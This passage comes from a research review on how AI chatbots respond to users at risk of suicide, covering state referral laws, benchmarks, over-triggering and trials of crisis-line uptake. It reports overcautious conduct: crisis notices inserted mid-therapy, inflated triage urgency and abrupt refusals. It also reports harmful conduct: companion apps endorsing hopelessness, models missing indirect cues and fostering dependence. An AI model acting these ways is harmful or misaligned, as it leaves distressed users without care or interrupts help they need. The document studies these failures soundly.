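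A referral duty would address only part of what went wrong. The companion apps averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, such as endorsing a user's hopelessness, compared with 5.0 for the general assistants. Grok 4.3 was nearly as bad as the apps. It recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, but 82.5% of them contained at least five harmful instances. An operator could add a hotline number to every reply without removing the harmful sentences.

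### Why chatbots miss indirect signs

General assistants do much worse when a user only hints at suicide. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using scenarios clinicians wrote. They ran each scenario with and without an instruction that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put the teenager's safety first.

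| Failure rate | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 safety criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Self-harm | close to 75% | close to 75% |

The instruction greatly reduced behaviour it explicitly discouraged, such as encouraging a teenager to depend on the chatbot. It did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, presumably because a chatbot can't apply an instruction about danger it hasn't detected. These rates overstate how often a typical conversation would fail, because Mock and colleagues ran several versions of each scenario and counted the scenario as a failure if the chatbot failed any version.

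Smaller models have the same weakness. Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026), in *TherapyProbe*, tested three open mental health chatbots. The chatbots gave crisis resources in response to 85–92% of direct questions about suicide, but all three sometimes failed when a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over many turns. These failures were found by a program designed to search for them, so the results don't show how common they are. The researchers recommend a lower detection threshold for users whose history suggests a higher risk. This follows from the threshold model, since an ambiguous remark is more likely to be serious if the user talked about suicide last week.

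Peart and colleagues found that signs of depression, psychosis and abuse are harder for chatbots to catch when they are spread over a conversation. They cite a study of suicide risk in which three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of conversations when the user's messages arrived as one prompt, but in only 50% when the same messages arrived over five turns. The single prompt also included an instruction to consider everything the user had said, which probably explains some of the difference.

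Peart and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from companies protecting themselves. A company can write a policy for explicit statements of suicidal intent, test the replies and defend them later. That is much harder to do for five passing remarks about sleep and appetite. New York's and California's laws also apply to expressions of suicidal thoughts, so a company that built its safeguards around the legal trigger would get roughly the results seen in these tests.

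When Peart and colleagues scattered the cues through a conversation, Claude Opus 5 met the support workers' standard 87% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 3% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same statutes, so this difference is evidence against the law being the main cause. The companies train their models differently and have different written guidelines for them. Peart and colleagues think the guidelines may matter, but they could not test this.

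Chatbots also often fail after noticing a sign of risk. Nine of the chatbots in SAFE-Teen save the reasoning they produce before replying, and Mock and colleagues had a language model compare that reasoning with the reply. When the reasoning didn't identify the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but didn't include every step the situation called for, 58% failed. When it included every step, 14% failed. The cases in which a chatbot planned every step may have been easier, and saved reasoning can leave things out. But these results suggest that a better detector would help little unless the developer also taught the model what to do next.

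*DistressBench* (2026), a test from the company Scale AI, found the same gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one required action, such as naming the appropriate crisis service. The strongest of the 25 models did so in 15.9% of such conversations.

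### What chatbots do when a user says no

Nearly every general model refers a user who states suicidal thoughts plainly. The most thorough evidence comes from Nepal and colleagues, who ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians adapted from the Columbia scale. Five statements expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active suicidal thoughts, and five an intention to act.

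Each time the chatbot recommended help outside the conversation, up to ten times, the simulated user declined, for example by writing "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." Then the user asked to change the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history.

All 2,550 conversations included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. One of the passive statements was almost identical to our meal planner's remark about not waking up. The chatbots reliably caught it when it was the only thing the user had said. Catching it between two questions about ingredients is much harder.

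The chatbots responded very differently after the first refusal. Nepal and colleagues measured persistence, the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. The average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table shows five of the 17 chatbots.

| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | ChatGPT's default model | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
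| **Replies after a refusal that:** | | | | | |
| urged outside help | 99.9% | 94.5% | 43.1% | 28.5% | 2.6% |
| asked about safety | 2.0% | 97.0% | 98.4% | 79.9% | 100% |
| asked about barriers to getting help | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 12.2% | 0% |
| **After the change of subject:** | | | | | |
| conversations with a new referral | 99.3% | 89.3% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 76.0% |
| replies that asked about safety | 0.7% | 90.7% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 22.7% |

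Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its recommendation to seek outside help almost every time but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every reply but stopped recommending outside help as soon as the user declined it. GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending help and also asked about safety, so a chatbot can do one without giving up the other.

Measuring persistence alone would also misrepresent Claude Opus 5.5, which gave up early but brought up outside help again in 76% of conversations after the user had moved on to medieval history. DeepSeek V4 Pro also gave up early, but it returned to the subject in only 1.3% of conversations. Giving someone a break and trying again later may be a sensible way to respond to a refusal.

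It isn't clear that GPT-5.6 Luna's approach is the best one. It asked about safety in nine out of ten replies to a person who was trying to talk about castles. That seems reasonable if the person had just said they intended to die that day. After a passive remark, asking that often might teach them not to mention such things again. The chatbots adjusted only slightly to severity. After a passive statement, they sustained an average of 3.0 refusals and returned to the referral in 40% of conversations. After a statement of intent, the figures were 4.3 and 68%.

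The most obvious omission is a question about barriers to seeking help, which appeared in only 2.0% of the replies that urged users to seek it. The answer could show that the user needs a different referral, not the same number again. Someone who fears that a helpline will call the police might agree to talk to a friend, and someone who can't speak privately at home might use a text line.

Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Similarly, in SAFE-Teen, when a simulated teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the teen-aware instruction, but by only 1.6 points with it. A line or two of instructions may therefore keep a chatbot from replacing the people it should refer the user to. Mock and colleagues also found that when a chatbot noted a risk in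 its reasoning but skipped a required step, it was almost always because the teenager had refused help.

### Newer versions persist less

In all five pairs of models that Nepal and colleagues compared, the newer version persisted less in recommending help after users refused it. Only OpenAI's models changed much. Persistence was already close to zero in the Claude models and stayed close to the maximum in the Gemini model. GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending help through all ten refusals in 66% of conversations, compared with 21% for its successor, GPT-6 Luna. For the Sol models, the figure fell from 55% to 26%.

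This could be an improvement if OpenAI replaced the repetition with something better. After a refusal, the GPT-6 models still asked about safety in at least 97% of replies, but they less often advised the user to put anything dangerous out of reach, which clinicians call means restriction. That advice fell from 95% of replies in GPT-5.6 Sol to 65% in GPT-6 Sol. It became more common in both pairs of Claude models, though it remained much rarer than in OpenAI's models.

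A chatbot satisfies New York's and California's laws once it has referred the user, and these simulated users mostly declined help without expressing suicidal thoughts again. A developer could therefore let its chatbot become less persistent without legal risk under those statutes, even though legal pressure for more referrals would not, on its face, produce models that refer less. The nearly universal first referral and the missing questions about barriers fit the multitask model's predictions well. But the results could have been the same without referral laws, and nobody ran the same script before the laws took effect to provide a comparison.

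The researchers sent their messages from Virginia, which is not one of the twelve states with a companion chatbot law. The models still referred users to help, so developers either have reasons other than these laws for referring users or have built one version for the whole country.

### Crisis lines in the middle of therapy

The clearest evidence of over-triggering comes from the simulated exposure therapy mentioned earlier. People with post-traumatic stress disorder usually avoid their traumatic memories, and this avoidance keeps the fear from fading, so the treatment depends on the patient continuing to focus on the memory.

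In one test scenario, a patient is reliving a car crash and shaking uncontrollably. A therapist following the protocol would ask the patient to rate their distress, which keeps them in the memory. A chatbot that gives out an emergency number interrupts the exercise and suggests that the memory itself is an emergency. The patient may become more convinced that they must avoid the memory.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* describes how four models responded to 250 such scenarios. Three other language models judged every reply, and the table shows how many of their 274 flags for misplaced crisis resources each of the four models received.

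| Model | Flagged insertions | Share of about 750 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 139 | 19% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 83 | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0.3% |

The shares are correct only if each flag is one judge's verdict on one reply, which seems to be how the researchers counted. If so, the judges flagged fewer than 274 separate replies, because several judges could flag the same one.

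Claude Sonnet's low count suggests that developers can avoid most over-triggering, and the study gives no sign that the count is low because Sonnet refers users too rarely. In the six scenarios with an imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, the judges gave Sonnet's replies an average of 0.72 out of 1 for appropriateness, compared with 0.22–0.33 for the other models. A model that was merely less likely to refer users should have done worse in these emergencies, though six scenarios are too few to settle the matter. Model size doesn't explain the results, since GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Qwen 3.5 and had fewer flags.

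Sonnet did less well on more severe versions of cognitive restructuring, an exercise in which a patient examines a distressing thought and works out a more balanced one. Its score for keeping safety messages from interfering fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Sonnet may have recognised the exposure exercises as therapy more easily than the restructuring ones.

Some of the 274 flags are debatable. Another model had classed 175 of the 250 scenarios as close to a crisis, and a chatbot that can't confirm a therapist is present has some reason to offer a crisis line. The judges agreed only moderately on whether crisis resources belonged in a reply (0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed even less on whether a reply was appropriate overall. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90, mainly because Opus penalised breaches of the exposure protocol while GPT-5.4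 rewarded warmth.

### What benchmarks reward

Developers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test conversations, to compare their models and show improvement. A benchmark that rewards referral but doesn't penalize needless referral gives developers the same one-sided incentive as the statutes.

VERA-MH is one of the best-known benchmarks for suicide risk. Nepal and colleagues say it scores whether a chatbot recognises the risk and directs the user to help such as crisis lines and emergency care. In validation, the grading language model's scores matched the consensus of licensed clinicians slightly better than the clinicians' scores matched one another. But a chatbot can do well on both recognition and redirection and still refer people who don't need a referral.

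DistressBench is more demanding because its criteria specify which service or safety step each scenario requires. A chatbot that gave everyone the same hotline number would lose points whenever the user needed something else. The benchmark's main finding is still about actions that models left out.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations on 200 simulated patients, with conversations of up to 20 turns. Almost every configuration scored near the maximum for clinical judgement, with an average of 99.8 out of 100. Scores for exploring the risk, which means finding out what a clinician would need to know, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. A developer would therefore improve its model's results most by teaching it to ask better questions, and adding hotline numbers would do little.

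K-Bench also includes 40 patients who are not at risk. Counting how often a model refers them could give a false-alarm rate, but the two headline scores, one for overall performance and one for handling risk, don't show this. Vowels and colleagues keep the test conversations secret so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from counting the referrals themselves.

A few researchers treat needless referral as a failure. The rubric in the exposure therapy study gave credit for crisis resources only when they were clinically indicated. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for chatbots that support family caregivers, lists "over-escalation" alongside missed crises, such as telling someone to call 988 when they are only venting. It also describes how a chatbot may drift toward either failure over a long relationship, by growing used to a caregiver's repeated expressions of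 stress or by reacting to every one.

### The missing false-alarm rate

No independent researcher appears to have published how often a chatbot gives crisis referrals in ordinary conversations with people who are not at risk, the figure that matters most for over-triggering. The companies' tests on harmless requests count refusals rather than crisis referrals. Nelson and colleagues measured false alarms for separate detection programs, but those results don't show what a chatbot would write.

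Peart and colleagues came close to testing for over-triggering. They ran their everyday conversation without any signs of distress as a control, but their analysis focused on whether models responded strongly enough when the signs were present. They recommend that future tests include mild remarks that don't indicate distress even when taken together, such as a mention of one late night, to check that a more alert model doesn't start interrupting people needlessly.

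The closest thing to a false-alarm rate comes from a test of how chatbots judge urgency. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 descriptions of people with mental health problems. They divided these equally among four levels of urgency: immediate care, care within 24 to 48 hours, care within a week, and routine care. For each description, each chatbot received one message with all the relevant facts and chose a level.

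The chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. In their other 763 mistakes, they recommended care that was too urgent. Therefore, in the roughly 1,260 trials that were not emergencies, they overestimated the urgency 61% of the time and never underestimated it. They did worst with people who needed an appointment within a week, choosing the right level of care only 19.6% of the time.

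This is a strong bias toward caution, but the 61% is not a false-alarm rate for chatbot users in general. Everyone in the test had a mental health problem, and the chatbots' instructions described the task as psychiatric triage. Clinicians didn't find the task easy either, since any two of them agreed on the right level only 63% of the time. A clinician who had to choose without asking any questions might also err toward urgency.

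The bias can change considerably from one version to the next. Each chatbot was tested on 28 emergencies, so missing one lowered its detection rate by 3.6 percentage points. The newer Gemini Pro model missed one more emergency than the older one, but its overall accuracy was 25 points higher. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points between the two Claude Sonnet models, though the newer one detected two more emergencies. The Claude change looks like a slightly lower threshold, and the Gemini change looks mostly like better judgement. Whether far fewer false alarms justify one more missed emergency depends on the ratio of harms in the threshold model.

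The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 that underestimated an emergency, so developers can't fix the problem by asking a chatbot to rate its confidence. An operator that wanted to refer users at, say, a 1% chance of risk would need another way to estimate that chance.

A direct test of over-triggering, like the one suggested earlier, would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write several hundred harmless conversations in which death comes up and many more in which it doesn't, since most of what people write doesn't involve death. They should report the two groups separately, because showing a crisis notice to a nurse who asks about warning signs is a much smaller error than showing one to someone who asks for a pasta recipe.

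### How test conversations differ from real ones

Most of these researchers tested the models through a programming interface, without the instructions, detectors and banners that companies add to their apps, but the laws regulate the apps. Nepal and colleagues' test of Claude, for example, couldn't record Claude.ai's crisis banner or the effect of its standing instructions. Results from the interface are most relevant to small companies that build a product on someone else's model and add little of their own. Only Liao and colleagues tested the apps that people use.

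Scripted users make comparisons between chatbots fair but unrealistic. In Nepal and colleagues' test, the simulated user ignored nearly every question about safety and sent the next line of the script. A real person might have answered that they were only exhausted, and the chatbot could then have sensibly dropped the referral, so the script gives a chatbot no benefit from asking a good question. The simulated users of Liao, Mock and Vowels do adapt to what the chatbot writes, but a language model playing a despairing teenager may not respond as a real one would. Clinicians thought the simulated teenagers in SAFE-Teen sounded realistic, but no teenager checked them.

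Language models also did most of the grading. Mock and colleagues' judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied, and agreement was noticeably weaker on whether the chatbot had met it. Nepal and colleagues had one person check 100 of more than 41,000 replies. Two language models agreed 98.6% of the time on the simpler question of whether a reply contained a referral, so the figures on referrals are more reliable than those on whether a reply was appropriate.

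### A test that could isolate a law's effect

None of these researchers compared places with and without a referral duty, but the laws that take effect in 2027 make that possible. Colorado's duty begins on 1 January 2027, so researchers have only a few weeks left to collect a baseline there. Georgia's begins on 1 July 2027, so they have time to run several rounds of tests before then.

The researchers would need accounts on the real apps in Colorado and in a state without such a duty, such as Virginia. They would run the same conversations in both states shortly before the law takes effect and several times afterwards. Some conversations should contain explicit statements of suicidal thoughts, refusals of help, or hints scattered through everyday requests, and others should be harmless. Graders should not know which state or date a transcript came from.

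The analysis is the one that economists use for natural experiments:

effect of the law = (change in Colorado) − (change in Virginia)

Subtracting Virginia's change removes the effect of anything the company did everywhere, such as releasing a new model or reacting to a lawsuit. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Conversations with a referral | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
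| User at risk, Colorado | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| User at risk, Virginia | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Harmless, Colorado | 2% | 6% | +4 points |
| Harmless, Virginia | 2% | 3% | +1 point |

Here the law raised referrals by 5 points for users at risk and by 3 points for everyone else. If 0.15% of a million users are at risk, the law would bring a referral to 75 more people who needed one and about 30,000 more who didn't, or roughly 400 false alarms for each additional referral that was needed. Someone who looked only at Colorado would have estimated three times the benefit, because most of the improvement would have happened without the law.

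With 2,000 independent conversations of each kind in each state and period, the standard errors would be about 1.9 points for users at risk and 0.8 points for harmless conversations, small enough to detect both effects. The conversations would need to use different scripts, because the result of running one script 2,000 times might depend on its particular wording.

The researchers should also score what chatbots do besides referring users. If Colorado's law led chatbots to give hotline numbers more often but ask about safety and barriers less often than in Virginia, that would be the best evidence yet of defensive design. If chatbots did both more often, the duty would have improved care.

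If the company uses the same version in both states, the formula gives an effect of zero even if Colorado's law changed the chatbot nationwide. Researchers could guard against this by adding users in a country without such a law. They could also test the underlying model through the programming interface on the same dates. If the app began to refer more people while the model stayed the same, the company must have changed something in the app, which is the part the law regulates.

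Companies may also change their chatbots before Colorado's law takes effect, so a baseline from the last weeks of December could already include some of the law's influence. For Georgia, and for any state that passes a law in 2027, researchers could avoid this by collecting the baseline while the bill is still in committee.

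## What users do with referrals, and what referrals do to trust

Tests with scripted users can show that a chatbot gives out a hotline number, but not whether a real person would use it. Many social media platforms automatically show hotlines to people who search for or post about suicide. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports that little research had examined whether young people use them. Researchers have run relevant trials on a search engine, a peer-support app and a Dutch helpline's website.

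### Hotlines beside search results

For *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (2023), Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues bought ads that appeared when people searched for terms related to suicide. Their first study ran in the United States for 16 days in 2019, and the ad led to a page with a link to the national hotline. Google showed the ad 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times and called the hotline 101 times, or about one call for every 163 times the ad appeared.

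Each call cost $13.57, which is cheap if the caller would not otherwise have called. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether that was the case. Onie and colleagues instead compare their results with advertising averages. About 15% of clicks on their ad led to a call, while about 4% of clicks on a typical ad lead to the action the advertiser wants. This comparison is weak because people searching for help with suicidal thoughts have little in common with people shopping.

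Google also shows its own hotline banner above the results of some suicide-related searches, so some callers had probably already scrolled past the number. Onie and colleagues mention "banner blindness", people's tendency, seen in eye-tracking studies, to ignore anything that looks like a banner. Users of Claude.ai may overlook Anthropic's crisis banner for the same reason.

The second study, in Australia in March 2022, randomly assigned people who clicked on the ad to a general version of a website or one written for their age group. Both versions had stories from people who had been through a crisis, calming activities and links to services, so the trial didn't compare a referral with no referral. Of 6,227 clicks, 1,419 (23%) led to what the researchers counted as engagement. But staying on the site for more than two minutes was enough to count, so the figure doesn't show how many people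 sought help.

Based on the published counts, about 25% of visitors engaged with the general version and 21% with the age-specific ones. This comparison is uncertain because the software should have split visitors equally but sent about 2,840 to the general version and 3,390 to the age-specific ones.

People whose searches explicitly mentioned wanting to die clicked on 3.5% of the ads they saw, compared with 5.1% for searches about troubles such as loneliness or debt and 6.3% for searches that asked for help. This fits a pattern called help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. Those in the explicitly suicidal group who clicked were more likely to engage with the site than those who clicked after searching about loneliness, debt or similar troubles, although the suicidal group made only 118 clicks. Nearly nine in ten clicks came from searches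 that didn't mention suicide at all, so the campaign's overall success rate is a poor measure of how well it worked for the people at highest risk. California's count of referrals will have the same problem because it won't separate them by severity.

### Asking what stands in the way

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether it helps to ask people why they might not use a crisis service. The trial ran on Koko, an anonymous app where users support one another. Morris co-founded Koko, which was then a for-profit company and now provides the safety-planning tool that Anthropic's banner links to.

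Koko's software and moderators flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group then went back to using the app. Koko asked the other group how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of reasons for holding back:

| Reason | Share of reluctant users who chose it |
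|---|---|
| Just want to chat | 53.1% |
| Don't want the police called | 42.5% |
| Thoughts too intense | 30.7% |
| Don't trust professionals | 19.7% |
| Don't have a phone | 13.7% |

When users tapped a reason, they got a short reply that took it seriously and corrected any misunderstanding. Those who feared the police, for example, read that emergency services get involved in fewer than 1% of cases.

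Several hours later, Koko asked users whether they had tried any of the services. In the group that got the extra questions, 48.9% said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That is one more person using a service for every 11 who got the questions. But only 41% of users answered the follow-up. If nobody who ignored it had used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person for every 23.

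*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar approach on the website of 113, the Dutch national helpline. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test there for suicidal thoughts. Around 70% score above the cutoff for severe thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The researchers recruited people with severe thoughts who said they were not very likely to get in touch, and asked each one why. Half then read a message about the reason they had given, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The others read general advice.

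| | Koko | Dutch helpline |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,580 | 1,222 |
| People with a result | 652 | 772 |
| Did the control group have to give a reason? | No | Yes |
| What researchers measured | Users' reports of having tried a service | Clicks on a link to the helpline |
| Result with a message about the reason | 48.9% | 33.1% |
| Result without it | 39.8% | 35.7% |

The Dutch message did not increase clicks. The study could have missed a small benefit by chance, but probably not one larger than about four percentage points.

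One explanation for the different results is that asking people what is stopping them helps more than the response they then get. Both groups in the Dutch trial had to answer that question, so any benefit from it would not show up as a difference between them. About a third of each group clicked through to the helpline, compared with the usual figure of under 10%. But these people had agreed to take part in a study and had to choose between "exit" and "helpline" buttons at the end, which alone could explain the increase. Koko's data give the explanation some support, because users who explored more of the menu were no more likely to report using a service, and which reasons they explored made no detectable difference.

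Koko's result may also be inflated. Among users who had told the app that they were not in crisis, 40.7% later said they had used a crisis service, about the same as in the control group as a whole. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some of them really had been in crisis. But some people may have said yes to please a friendly bot, and those who had just answered its questions about using a service had more reason to do so.

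Koko's menu left out one of the most common reasons users had first given for avoiding crisis services, that they weren't really in danger and could handle things themselves. The researchers could not know whether this was mistaken, and they worried that contradicting it would feel dismissive. The Dutch menu included a similar answer, "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", and it was the most popular choice. Our meal planner would probably choose it too. Asking them how often they have such thoughts might change that belief, but a fact about police call-outs can't.

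Neither trial had a group that got no referral, since few researchers would withhold a hotline number from someone who might be suicidal. The results therefore show that many people who see a bare hotline notice don't use it, but not how many get help because of one. Chatbots rarely ask about barriers now. Adding such a question brings a modest benefit at best, but it takes only a sentence or two, so it is sensible to try.

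Among Koko users who answered the follow-up, 14–19% said they had used Crisis Text Line, while only about 5% said they had used a suicide hotline. A notice that offers only a phone number may therefore lose people who would have sent a text.

### What Koko shows about false alarms

Koko's trial is also a rare real-world example of how a low base rate affects accuracy. In tests on more than 10,000 labelled posts, the classifier had a sensitivity of 64%, a specificity of 98% and a positive predictive value of 90%. Those figures imply that about 22% of the test posts were crises. In the trial, Koko flagged 5.4% of the people who posted. If the classifier had the same sensitivity and specificity there, only about 65% of its alarms would have been right.

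When Koko asked flagged users whether they were in crisis, 65.5% said they were. Roughly half of the others said they had been writing about someone else. These answers are only a rough measure of how accurate the automated flags were, because moderators also reviewed many of the posts and some users may have denied a real crisis. Still, the researchers had expected only about 10% of the alarms to be wrong. An operator that takes its false-alarm rate from a test set could also underestimate false alarms, on a much larger scale.

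### Trials a chatbot operator could run

Some newer projects use similar methods in a chat. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that follows fixed if-then rules to address people's reasons for not using services such as 988. In a *feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning*, researchers randomly assigned 51 adolescents with recent suicidal thoughts to one of three single sessions, including a chat that helped them make a crisis plan. A trial this small can show that the method is practical, but it would detect only very large effects.

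A large operator would have enough users to test whether asking about barriers raises the use of crisis services. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 answers in each group, or some 3,700 users per group at Koko's response rate. OpenAI could recruit enough users in about a week, even if only one in a hundred of the people who discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT agreed to take part.

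An operator could also estimate the effect of a referral without withholding one from anyone who would normally get it. If its system shows a notice to everyone with a risk score above 0.80, the operator could compare users who score 0.81, who see the notice, with users who score 0.79, who don't see it but are otherwise almost the same. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. Researchers could ask both groups a few days later whether they had contacted anyone. The result would apply only to users near the threshold, but they are the ones who would gain or lose a referral if a law led the operator to move the threshold.

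### Feeling rejected, and changing one's mind

Trials of service use don't show how a referral feels to the person who gets it. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people about times when a chatbot refused to continue or steered them elsewhere. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

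One man had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend. When it stopped talking about a subject and told him to seek help, he became angry and sad. He later decided that it "did the right thing" and wished he had listened sooner. He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

Another user, who has a disability, would not call 988. She said the service had once checked her location, and she worried that a call could bring police to her door. When a third mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He found this infantilising because he already knew he could do that. A referral seems to help most when it tells people something they don't know or offers something they can use.

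The professionals generally supported referral because they thought chatbots were too unpredictable to handle a crisis. But one said that giving users only a crisis number could make it seem as if the AI was "hanging up on them". Another warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. One professional suggested going slightly beyond a bare number by asking which the user would be more likely to try, 988 or Crisis Text Line. Making even a small choice can remind people that they have some control.

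In the survey, participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals averaged 4.07 and users 3.64, both near neutral. The two groups together rated the long-term effects (4.07) better than the short-term ones (3.49), which fits the story of the man who changed his mind. But these ratings can't settle whether crisis referrals help, because the examples came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, and some had nothing to do with suicide, such as a chatbot that declined to write an angry letter.

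Tang and colleagues worry that laws like California's SB 243 encourage standard replies that are easy to defend in court, much like the ones their participants found dismissive. That may well happen. But the participants' most painful experiences came when the chatbot withdrew, and SB 243 does not require a chatbot to stop talking. An operator that ends the conversation chooses to do so, even if it is responding to legal risk.

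How people respond to a referral also seems to depend on how they already feel about the chatbot. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* reports interviews with 15 users of other digital mental health tools, 11 of whom had received emergency numbers. People who found the tool helpful also appreciated the numbers, and one had used them on bad nights. People who were frustrated with the tool saw similar messages as boilerplate. If this holds for chatbots, an operator could make its referrals more effective by improving the rest of the conversation.

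### Does an abrupt refusal do harm of its own?

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for what some of these users described. It refers to the psychological harm that occurs when a safety rule suddenly ends an emotional conversation. The harm is secondary because it comes from the safety measure, not the original problem.

The argument rests on an analogy with therapy, where ethical codes forbid therapists to abandon their clients. A user who confides in a chatbot may become attached to it. If it suddenly switches from warm replies to a scripted warning, the user may feel abandoned, and people with a history of rejection may feel this most. Users who feel abandoned may then be less willing to seek help from anyone.

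Ni and Yang say plainly that this is a hypothesis. They support it with theory, earlier interviews and an anonymous social media post, none of which can show that the refusal caused lasting harm. People who reach a chatbot's safety limits are often in a bad state already, so they might have felt just as bad an hour later if the conversation had continued. (Ni founded a company that works on human–AI interaction in education and mental health.)

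The proposed remedy is to end the conversation gradually. The chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings, explains that a rule limits what it can discuss, offers a choice of next steps and helps the user plan one of them. This could also backfire, because it prolongs a conversation that the system has flagged as dangerous. Ni and Yang want trials to test whether it does.

A good test would randomly assign users who reach a safety limit to either an abrupt or a gradual ending, with the same crisis services offered in both. Researchers would need to measure users' distress before the refusal, straight afterwards and a week later, and ask whether they had contacted a service or a friend. If the abrupt group felt worse straight afterwards but no worse a week later, the refusal would be unpleasant but not harmful in Ni and Yang's sense. If fewer people in the abrupt group sought help, the hypothesis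 would have serious support, and ending conversations abruptly would be hard to defend as the cautious option.

### Approving of referrals without following them

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, looked at a larger group of people at risk. They first searched 3.3 million Reddit posts for people who discussed both AI and severe distress, and developed categories from 230 of them. Coders often disagreed about which category a passage belonged to, with agreement of 0.56 for the broad categories and 0.48 for the detailed ones, where 1 is perfect. So the researchers used the categories to design a survey, not to count how common each experience was.

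They then surveyed 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support and had recent mental health problems. Just over half (51.5%) had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and most (71.3%) were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person, chosen by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry someone.

A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of participants, and 97.9% of those thought it should do so. But participants who got this suggestion more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association). By contrast, suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of participants contacting someone they trusted.

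This doesn't prove that suggesting a friend works better. Almost everyone had received a professional referral, so there are few people to compare them with, and the uncertainty range for the 1.09 is 0.66 to 1.86. People with close friends may also mention them more, giving the chatbot a reason to suggest calling one. The idea is still easy to test. For someone who fears being a burden, help with writing a short message to a friend may be more useful than the friend's name alone.

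Participants also ranked six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about suicide. Three replies continued the conversation, and three offered crisis services or a handover to a human. The most popular reply acknowledged the user first and then offered crisis services. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

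Scores based on these rankings range from −3 (always prefers more conversation) to +3 (always prefers services or a handover). The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. The people most likely to need a handover were therefore the least keen on one, though on average they had almost no preference either way. A chatbot that keeps talking while it offers a referral would suit them better than one that makes them choose between the two.

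### What people might stop telling a chatbot

If a chatbot may alert someone else, users can avoid the alert by never mentioning suicide. A referral alone gives them much less reason to avoid the subject.

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% of participants had turned to AI partly because they feared what would happen if they told a professional. These users might stop confiding in a chatbot that could alert the authorities. One worried that a hospital stay would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and for that person such a chatbot would be no safer than a doctor. But only 5.9% gave distrust or fear of the system as their most important reason for using AI, so most would still have other reasons to confide in it.

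Teenagers may be more sensitive to alerts. Young people often avoid in-person care partly because they fear that it will automatically involve their parents or other caregivers, according to Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026). Parental alerts would raise the same fear about chatbots. An alert might be the quickest way to get help for a teenager with supportive parents, but it could close off the only outlet for one whose parents are part of the problem.

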